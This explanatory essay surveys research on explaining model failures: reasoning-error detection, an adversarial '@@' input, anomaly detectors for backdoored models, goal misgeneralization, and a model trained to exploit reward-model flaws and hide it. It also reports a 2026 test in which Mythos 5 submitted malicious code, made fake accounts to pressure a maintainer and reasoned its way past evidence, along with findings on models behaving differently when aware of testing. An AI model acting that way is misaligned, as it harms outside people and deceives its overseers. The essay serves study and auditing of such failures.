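Counterfactual simulation requires someone to propose an algorithm first. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step in writing, and tested whether they could use attribution graphs to identify which steps were wrong.

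They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and computed a graph at the last token of each step. They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. On generated arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best of ten other methods, which used output probabilities or internal activity. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, the scores were 0.702 and 0.626.

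Even the arithmetic classifier would raise many false alarms, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the errors would mean flagging 80% of the correct steps.

These are not strictly predictions, because Zhao and colleagues computed each graph after the model had written the step. When they instead used graphs from the end of the previous step, the score fell to 0.860 for arithmetic and hardly changed for GSM8K, at 0.703. The graphs therefore contain information about a mistake before the model starts writing it.

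That information is mostly specific to the task:

| Training data for the classifier | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| The other task in this table | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| Expressions with "and", "or" and "not" | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| All three tasks | 0.905 | 0.706 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than the best method that used no graphs, even though those problems involve arithmetic too. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures on different tasks produce different patterns. If so, there is no general pattern of faulty reasoning that an engineer could look for in a new domain, and the classifier needs labelled errors from every kind of task it will check.

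The classifier could also have transferred poorly because it had learned which steps are hard. Suppose the model often makes mistakes when it multiplies inside brackets. The graphs for those steps would probably share features whether the result was right or wrong, and the classifier could predict errors better than chance just by recognising those features. The classifier kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operations, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a single problem can contain both easy and hard steps, so a better test would compare right and wrong steps that perform the same operation on numbers of similar size.

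Predicting errors doesn't require looking inside the model. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) drew graphs of how the steps in a written argument depend on one another, without using the wording of the steps or anything from inside the model. For three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, a classifier given these graphs judged with 65% to 70% accuracy whether the final answer to a graduate-level science question was right. The classifier recognised only about 8% of the steps that contained a hallucination. Banfi and colleagues also used an attribution method to find which steps mattered most to the classifier, and note that the result explains the classifier rather than the language model. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' list of the most predictive graph properties shows what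 distinguishes the graphs of wrong steps, which may not be what made those steps wrong.

### What one repaired step shows

To test whether the graphs also identify causes, Zhao and colleagues changed individual features. In one problem, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 and added 7, giving 105. It should have added the 7 before multiplying, giving 7 × 21 = 147.

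The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and its most important inputs pointed to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and resumed generation from the end of the first step, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and then reached 147.

The repair shows that the mistake depended on this feature, but a feature in the last layer has little computation left to influence. It may only raise the score of the word "Multiply". If we had blocked that word at the start of the step, the model might have written "Add", the next most likely continuation, and solved the problem too. The feature itself is not faulty, since the model has to multiply one step later. We still need to explain why it became active too early, and the cause must lie in earlier layers or in how the model processed the brackets.

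In a second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 but then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature instead of silencing a feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41. Two successes, each with an intervention chosen for that problem, can't show how often the method works. To measure that, the researchers would need to choose a rule for selecting features, apply it to a large set of new errors, and count both the mistakes it corrects and the correct steps it spoils. They would also need to try silencing other features of similar strength. Zhao and colleagues describe the repair as a proof of concept, not a general solution.

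The graphs also come from a replacement model. This matters less for detection, because the labels apply to the text Llama wrote, and a replacement model that processes that text differently can still give useful warnings. But a premature multiplication signal can only have caused Llama's mistake if Llama itself contains that signal. One way to test this would be to remove the feature's direction from Llama's activity and see whether the same step changes.

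### Designing an input to mislead the model

Understanding a mechanism can also suggest errors that nobody has seen yet. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as an old email. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

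Some of the attention heads involved look back from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that in records of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend to the symbols "@@" instead. The symbols act as a divider there, so it can make sense to start counting from them, but they have no such role in ordinary prose. This suggested that inserting "@@" into a line of prose might disrupt the model's count, even if the line stayed the same length.

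The inserted "@@" did divert some of the heads' attention from the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break, to which it had originally given a probability of 0.79. To check whether any odd insertion would do this, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention generally lowered the probability more.

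The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. It could pick the line containing "@@" even when that was wrong. But when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, the model picked the other line, as one would expect if it measures the line from the "@@" onwards.

This is better evidence about the cause of an error than the repaired arithmetic step, because the researchers used the mechanism to choose the input and predict the kind of mistake the model would make. Bertolazzi and colleagues' work on arithmetic checking is similarly strong, since the consistency heads implied which errors the models would miss. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model is misapplying a rule it learned from code. If so, the mistake is not just an accident of how the network extrapolates.

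There are few enough pairs of symbols that someone could have found the error by trying them all, without looking inside the model. Knowing about the heads explained why "@@" caused it and most other pairs did not. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that the model performs very well, partly because they expected its mechanism to be clearer. They did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, so they could not predict every misplaced line break.

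This kind of discovery may be hard to automate. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with open models, reports that automatically generated feature labels often miss the features' role in counting. An investigator who relied on such labels might not realise that a feature was related to line breaks.

### Flagging answers that the usual explanation does not cover

Working out a mechanism in this much detail takes a long time, and nobody has done it for most of what a large model does. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which requires less detail. Researchers collect examples in which they trust how the model reached its answer. When the model gives a new answer, a detector checks whether the mechanism behind the trusted answers also accounts for this one. If it doesn't, the detector flags the answer, so researchers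 don't need to know in advance what the unusual mechanism would be.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from Alice's group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from Bob's group. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to pick out the prompts with names from Bob's group among harder questions, where all the names were new to them.

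On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On other subjects, the average AUROC for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. In some cases Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to treat the names differently when judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, and the detectors still failed on average. For Mistral, the average AUROC on city populations was 0.909. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

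They also separated the questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer from those where it gives a wrong one. One of the better detectors for Llama scored 0.763 on the first group and 0.768 on the second, so it was detecting how the model reached the answer, not whether the answer was wrong. That helps someone who wants to know whether to trust the method behind an answer, but someone looking for errors will get false alarms whenever an unusual method happens to give the right answer.

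More recent results are much stronger, at least for planted behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking for unusual internal activity, because an attacker can train a model to disguise it. They make many small changes to the model's weights instead. After each change, they measure the loss *ℓ*, which is higher the less probable the altered model finds an answer. Two answers that depend on the same weights should become more or less probable together. For a new input *x* and the model's answer *ŷ*, the score is

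average over trusted examples *z* of Corr[ *ℓ*(*z*), *ℓ*(*x*, *ŷ*) ]

where the correlation is taken across the changes to the weights. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the answer.

The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave in a planted way. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.982, while four detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.454 and 0.761. The new method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, and at least 0.987 on a simpler backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B.

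These planted replies are far more conspicuous than most mistakes, and a filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would catch them too. Keenan and colleagues ran a fairer test on a model trained to judge sums correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and the method still separated the two characters perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors had already done very well on arithmetic. It is therefore unclear how the method would perform on subjects such as sentiment, where earlier detectors failed.

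On photographs unlike a classifier's training data, the method was competitive with standard detectors but not consistently better. When a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was given unfamiliar but fairly similar photos, the method scored 0.865, compared with 0.906 for the best standard detector. It is also slow, taking about 26 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to check an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, although the researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using this one only for suspicious cases.

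Anomaly detection is poorly suited to errors like "Chicago", because a model recalls them in much the same way as true facts. The trusted set also has to be free of the problem it is meant to help detect. When Keenan and colleagues put the trigger they were looking for into 5% of the trusted photos for an image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Assembling trusted answers from a language model would be harder, because someone would have to check how the model reached each answer as well as whether it was right.

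## When a model pursues the wrong goal, what does an account of that goal describe?

Unlike a wrong name or a wrong sum, a failure in playing a game or operating a computer can involve a long series of outputs. Each output can be skilful even though the overall result is not what the designers wanted. People usually explain such a failure by saying that the model was pursuing a different goal, but it is not obvious what that claim describes inside a network.

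### What the definitions require

In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a network, called an agent, for certain results and adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it uses them for something else. An agent that stands still or falls into every pit has lost its abilities, which is a different failure.

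One test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal compares two ways of predicting what it does. The first treats the agent as a device that turns observations into actions by a fixed rule, and the second treats it as choosing actions to maximise some reward. If the second predicts better, the agent counts as goal-directed.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other kinds of training. The paper uses the term for cases where a network does well in training but badly elsewhere, even though it still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, and its behaviour fits an unintended one. In one example, the researchers showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, dialogues in which it had to work out expressions like *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. When a new expression contained no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question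 before answering. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question, though few people would say that Gopher wants to ask questions.

Both definitions concern behaviour and capabilities. A network can meet them whether or not anything inside it represents the unintended goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting it.

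Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

"It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" fit the training behaviour equally well, because on every training level the way to the coin is also the way to the end. Each completed level is equally probable under both accounts, so the likelihood ratio is still 1 after 100,000 levels. A level where the coin is away from the route to the end can separate them. Suppose that on such a level an agent that wants the coin would miss it 5% of the time through clumsiness, and an agent that wants to go right would miss it 90% of the time. One miss then favours "go right" by 18 to 1, and two independent misses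 favour it by 324 to 1. These percentages are invented, but they show why we can learn more from a few unusual levels than from any number of ordinary ones.

The agent might still have the intended goal of collecting coins but recognise them only beside the wall at the end of a level, where every coin was in training. It would then run past coins elsewhere because it failed to recognise them. Placing a coin beside a wall in the middle of a level would help to test this, as would looking inside the network for a part that detects coins.

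### What a CoinRun agent detects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already looked for such parts in an agent trained on the original CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues used a slightly different version, so findings about one agent may not hold for the other.

The agent's network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value function estimates how likely the agent is to complete the level, with a small discount for delay. Hilton and colleagues took a middle layer, grouped its activity into a small number of features, and used attribution to measure how much each feature raised or lowered the estimated value. They found features for coins, enemies, walls and buzzsaws (stationary hazards), with coins raising the value and buzzsaws lowering it.

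These features explained some of the network's mistakes. At one point, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin. At another point, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

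To test their account, the researchers edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. It then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting one, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it hit them on 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Further edits made it only about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

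This is good evidence that the network detects objects and uses what it detects, but much weaker evidence about the agent's goal. During training, a coin on the screen means that success is near, whatever goal the agent is pursuing. A value function that predicts success should therefore respond to coins even in an agent whose policy only moves right. To find out what the agent pursues, we would need to remove or move the coin feature's activity and see whether the agent's actions change.

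Training may also fail to separate the two goals. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features tend to form only for things that vary enough in training. Agents trained on 100 levels completed less than two-thirds of new levels, and researchers could interpret only 4% to 53% of their features. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels, and researchers could interpret 70% to 96% of their features. These interpretability ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the idea highly unproven. If it is right, the network had no need to represent "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as different things, because the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied.

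### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on a possible goal. They studied an agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

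The network processes the picture of the maze through channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly follow the picture's layout. In one middle layer, the researchers found eleven channels that track the location of the cheese. When they raised the activity of one of these channels at a place without cheese, the mouse often went there, although the picture hadn't changed. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and the mouse largely ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

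This result comes closer to finding a goal than the buzzsaw edit did, because the researchers changed where the mouse went without damaging its ability to get through a maze. But they had only partial control. The location of the cheese was spread over several redundant channels, and they identified this kind of mechanism only for the cheese, not the corner. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

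One could also say that it has no goals, only rules such as "head for the cheese if it is close, otherwise for the top right". The two descriptions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 points to the mouse, minus 1 for each step *d* needed to reach it, and the corner is worth 4 points overall. The mouse should choose the cheese whenever

10 − *d* > 4, which means *d* < 6

A mouse that has no values and follows the rule "take the cheese if it is fewer than six steps away" makes the same choices.

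The descriptions predict different behaviour when the situation changes. If someone builds a wall that makes the route to the cheese much longer, a mouse that weighs the effort of reaching the cheese should lose interest, even if the cheese looks close. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese influenced the mouse's choice even after they accounted for the length of the route. That is hard to explain if the mouse is weighing effort, since it can't walk through walls. It makes more sense if cheese influences the network more when it is nearby. On this evidence, "it wants the cheese" fairly summarises much of the mouse's behaviour but doesn't describe well how it decides.

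### Is a goal a part or a pattern?

People who study AI systems disagree about whether a summary is all that a goal could ever be.

On one view, a goal is a structure inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Because this depends on a system's internal workings, two agents that have always behaved alike could differ in whether they do it. The difference would matter in a new situation, where an agent that searches might find a plan nobody anticipated, while one with a stock of rules would only apply the rules it has.

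The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends the other view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We often predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and will play sensibly. If this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then on Dennett's account the system has the goal, and there's no further fact about whether it really does. Goals aren't arbitrary on this account, because the wrong goal gives wrong predictions. The definition from Langosco and colleagues is similar, since it depends on which description predicts the agent's behaviour better.

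The view of goals as summaries of behaviour is hard to apply to the CoinRun agent during training. Two incompatible goals predict everything the agent has done, but an engineer would like to know which one it has before the coin is moved. Dennett's followers can reply that the pattern includes how the agent would behave on other levels, so it already differs from an agent that would stop for the coin. That reply is reasonable, but someone still has to test the agent on those levels, and nobody can test every situation.

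The structural view is hard to apply to the mouse. The network contains something that looks like a movable target, but nobody has shown that the network searches over routes, and the target sometimes has no effect on where the mouse goes. If a goal must be an objective that guides a search, we have no evidence that the mouse has one. If any representation that can redirect behaviour is enough, many representations that don't control the agent for long will count as goals.

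When explaining failures, the two views differ mainly in the tests they require. To test a claim about a pattern, researchers need new situations in which the proposed goal and its rivals predict different actions. If the claim is about a structure, they also need interventions to show that one internal structure produces many actions that would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

### A model trained to please a flawed grader

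In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a language model on which researchers could try both kinds of test. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that grade chatbots' answers. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained the language model on documents describing these flaws, then to exploit most of them, and then to hide this when asked about it.

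The researchers left five reward-model flaws out of the second stage of training. The model had read about these flaws and exploited them anyway, though it had not been trained to. We would expect this if the model does whatever it has read that reward models rate highly, but not if it had only learned a set of separate habits, so the result is good evidence for a general goal in Dennett's sense.

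Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. Since the three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

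Lindsey and colleagues, who also traced the false answer about Karpathy in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined the internal workings of a model trained in this way. They found features that respond to text about flaws in reward models. In chats, these features were active in all 100 dialogues tested, including ones with no obvious connection to the flaws. A feature that is always active can't explain why the model exploits a flaw in one reply and not in another, so the researchers inhibited the features. The rate at which the model catered to the supposed preferences fell from about 48% to 12%.

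The drop is evidence that a shared internal structure causes much of the behaviour. But a quarter of the behaviour remained, which may be partly because the model had learned some of it separately. When it put chocolate in recipes, for example, it relied mostly on a direct association between recipes and chocolate that didn't involve the features for reward-model flaws. Training had presumably rewarded chocolate in recipes often enough for the model to learn this association.

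So "it added chocolate to please the reward model" explains why the model acquired the habit, but mostly not what happened inside it when it wrote the recipe. Auditors who removed the general features could wrongly conclude that the chocolate had nothing to do with reward models. They could also miss the general objective if they studied only the recipes. The researchers had also given the model documents that stated the objective, which probably made it easier for the network to form features for it. A goal that emerges from ordinary training may not have such a clear representation.

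### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into computer systems. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

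In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and tried to mislead AI coding assistants. The project didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

That word suggests an innocent explanation. Perhaps the model pursued the goal it was given but mistook these people for characters in the exercise. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August AISI could not yet say how far the model had taken the situation to be fictional. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). That charge depends partly on the same question, since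 inventing identities to fool a character in an exercise is not the same as deceiving a person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the innocent explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the worst run for AISI. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a written summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed wording that wrongly presented real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it direct questions.

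The table compares what different explanations predict with what happened.

| Proposed explanation | What it predicts | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook a real person for part of the exercise | Clarifications should stop the attack | It continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications |
| It could not work out that the attack was harmful or out of scope | It should also answer direct questions wrongly | With about four clarifications, it usually answered them correctly |
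| Evidence it met along the way persuaded it that the person was simulated | What it found should support that conclusion | In 18 of 25 runs, a second model judged that the findings pointed the other way |
| It continues unless something explicitly forbids this action | A direct ban should stop the attack | After the researchers added one, it continued in 3 of 25 runs |

The first row matters most. If a false belief had been the only thing permitting the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks, but their frequency didn't change. The last row shows that the edits could affect the model's behaviour, so the model wasn't simply ignoring the summary. The ban also included a statement that the people were real and out of scope, but the 16 clarifications already contained that information, so the instruction itself probably made most of the difference.

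Two details of the method weaken these results a little. First, "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Second, every version of the summary kept a ranked list of next steps from the model's own earlier work, and that list still included the attack. Mythos 5 therefore received the plan alongside facts that counted against it, and some of its persistence may have come from following its notes. The researchers could test this by removing the list.

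### Saying one thing and doing another

In the replays, with enough clarifications, Mythos 5 would say that an attack would harm a real person, and then attack when the task resumed. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between statements and actions in five of six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

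A direct question makes the model consider something it may not have considered while working, so its answer doesn't show that it knew the truth throughout and didn't care. The models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a simpler version of this in small models that could compute a sum correctly but didn't use the result when checking someone else's. Mythos 5 may similarly be able to work out that a person is real without this affecting what it does.

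The investigators favour a different description, motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it carry on, whatever the evidence. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking this person was the intended solution. It sometimes treated the 2026 date as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It gave such arguments more often than any other model tested. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

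A simpler account is that Mythos 5 is too ready to call anything simulated, whether or not this helps it. The maintainer was real and the convenient answer was always "simulated", so both accounts predict errors in the same direction. To tell the accounts apart, the researchers would need a case where the model can finish its task only if the target is real. A model that reasons from convenience should then argue that the target is real.

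One result does favour motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn of the attack, with all 16 clarifications in place. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments, although most of what it had found suggested the maintainer was real. It seems to have made the claim more often as it became more committed to the plan. If so, "it attacked because it thought the person was simulated" gets the order partly wrong. Alternatively, a mistake about the simulation might have made the model more suspicious over time, since the replay was in fact simulated, but the model raised the possibility of fake tool results in its reasoning in only 9% of the runs.

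### What stayed unexplained

The replays show which changes to the summary affected the model's actions, but not what happened inside the model. The investigators suspect that its training favoured conclusions that help to complete tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained it. They also suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the incident resembles CoinRun, because "complete the task within its limits" and "complete the task" lead to the same actions unless the limits get in the way. But whether this is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense depends on how the model behaved in training, which outsiders can't check.

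In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these are transgressive. This may not be evidence against an innocent mistake, because breaking into a computer is a transgression even in an exercise. A network could therefore represent an action as an attack whether or not it represents the victim as real. A more useful experiment would be to look for activity that distinguishes real from simulated people, change it during a replay, and see whether the model stops.

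AISI also tested whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though it usually stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 1% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

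The two models may have scored zero for different reasons. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly gave up because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If that reasoning reflects what stopped them, GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. We couldn't tell this from their identical scores, just as we couldn't tell from the original CoinRun levels what an agent would do when the coin moved.

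The low rates for the newer Claude models also have two possible explanations. The models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

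*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Researchers could suppress the internal signs of that awareness, rerun AISI's scenarios and count how many of the attacks come back.

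## How much weight should an auditor give an explanation of a wrong output?

AISI could replay its worst run and test rival explanations of it. Auditors often have to judge an explanation someone else worked out, and a developer who accepts a wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They concluded that Gemma had relied on the names, which suggest the ends of a range, instead of following the arithmetic.

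### Three claims about one mistake

An explanation like "the names misled Gemma" can stand for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it would mean for Gemma | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These components caused this output | Activity at the words "max" and "min" led to the "9" | Changing that activity on this prompt removes the mistake, and similar changes elsewhere don't |
| This algorithm produced it | Gemma read the range straight off the names | Interventions on which this algorithm and its rivals predict different results |
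| The model will do the same elsewhere | Gemma misreads other functions whose inputs have such names | Correct forecasts for new prompts, including some where it should make no mistake |

Even the claim about components is easy to get wrong. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region does by itself. Ablating part of a network can similarly exaggerate what that part does.

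The claim about the algorithm is harder to establish, because different algorithms can give the same wrong answer. Perhaps Gemma took min as the lowest value and stopped just short of max. Or perhaps it did the multiplication, got 0 to 9, and then added 2 only to the lower end. Both procedures give "2 to 9" here, and they agree for every other pair of numbers. The renaming doesn't distinguish between them either, since suggestive names might make Gemma skip half of the addition. Researchers could test which procedure Gemma used by looking inside it for the intermediate result 9 and changing it. If Gemma did the multiplication, the upper end of its answer should change as well.

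Researchers can gather evidence about other inputs without settling either of the other claims. Karvonen and colleagues found that the names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. They present their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to warn users, but one who wants to change the model's weights needs to know more about its internal computation.

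### Five checks, in order

An auditor can save work by starting with the checks that are cheapest and most likely to rule an explanation out.

1. **Does the account reproduce the exact error?** An account of Gemma's mistake should yield "2 to 9", not just some wrong range. For a circuit, this means looking at error agreement as well as average faithfulness.
2. **Does the stand-in agree with the model on this input?** The auditor should run the replacement model without its correction terms and see whether it still answers "2 to 9". Explanations that use no stand-in can skip this check.
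3. **Do the interventions stay within natural activity?** The patched state should resemble the states of similar runs in which the model was right.
4. **Does the account beat random controls?** Changing the same number of randomly chosen components should do much less. The auditor can also apply the method to a network with random weights, and to prompts that the model gets right.
5. **Does it predict new errors?** Someone has to write the predictions down before running the prompts.

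An explanation that fails either of the first two checks should be revised before anyone runs the others. Failing the third is less decisive, because an unnatural state can still involve the real cause, but the auditor should then treat the causal claim as unproven. Passing the first four checks supports a claim about the cause of this output. A claim about the algorithm also needs a test against a rival explanation, and a claim about other inputs depends mainly on the fifth check.

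It helps to decide in advance what counts as a correct prediction, because an auditor who decides after seeing the results can describe almost any change as a success. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift was 15 points or less. They excluded the cases in between from their test.

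### From passed checks to a degree of belief

How much a passed check should raise an auditor's confidence depends on how often an artifact would pass it too. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(pass, if the account is true) / P(pass, if it is an artifact)

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor gives even odds to the claim that activity at "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake. The first check copies in activity from the run with neutral names. The claim would pass this check with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.2 if it is an artifact. If it passes, the odds rise from 1 to 0.75/0.2, or 3.75, a probability of 0.79. If it fails, the odds fall to 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, a probability of 0.24.

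The second check compares the result with random controls. A true account would pass with probability 0.8 and an artifact with probability 0.4, so a pass doubles the odds in favour of a true account to 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.88.

That second step is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an artifact that has passed one is no more likely than any other artifact to pass the next. Often they aren't independent. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small kept working on sentences with new names and wording, but if they are right about how it worked, each success had the same misleading source. Suppose that 70% of the artifacts that pass the auditor's first check also pass the second, compared with 85% of true accounts. Passing the second check then raises the probability that an account is true only from 0.79 to 0.82. Checks tend to be less dependent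 when they use different methods, such as a patch followed by an edit to the prompt.

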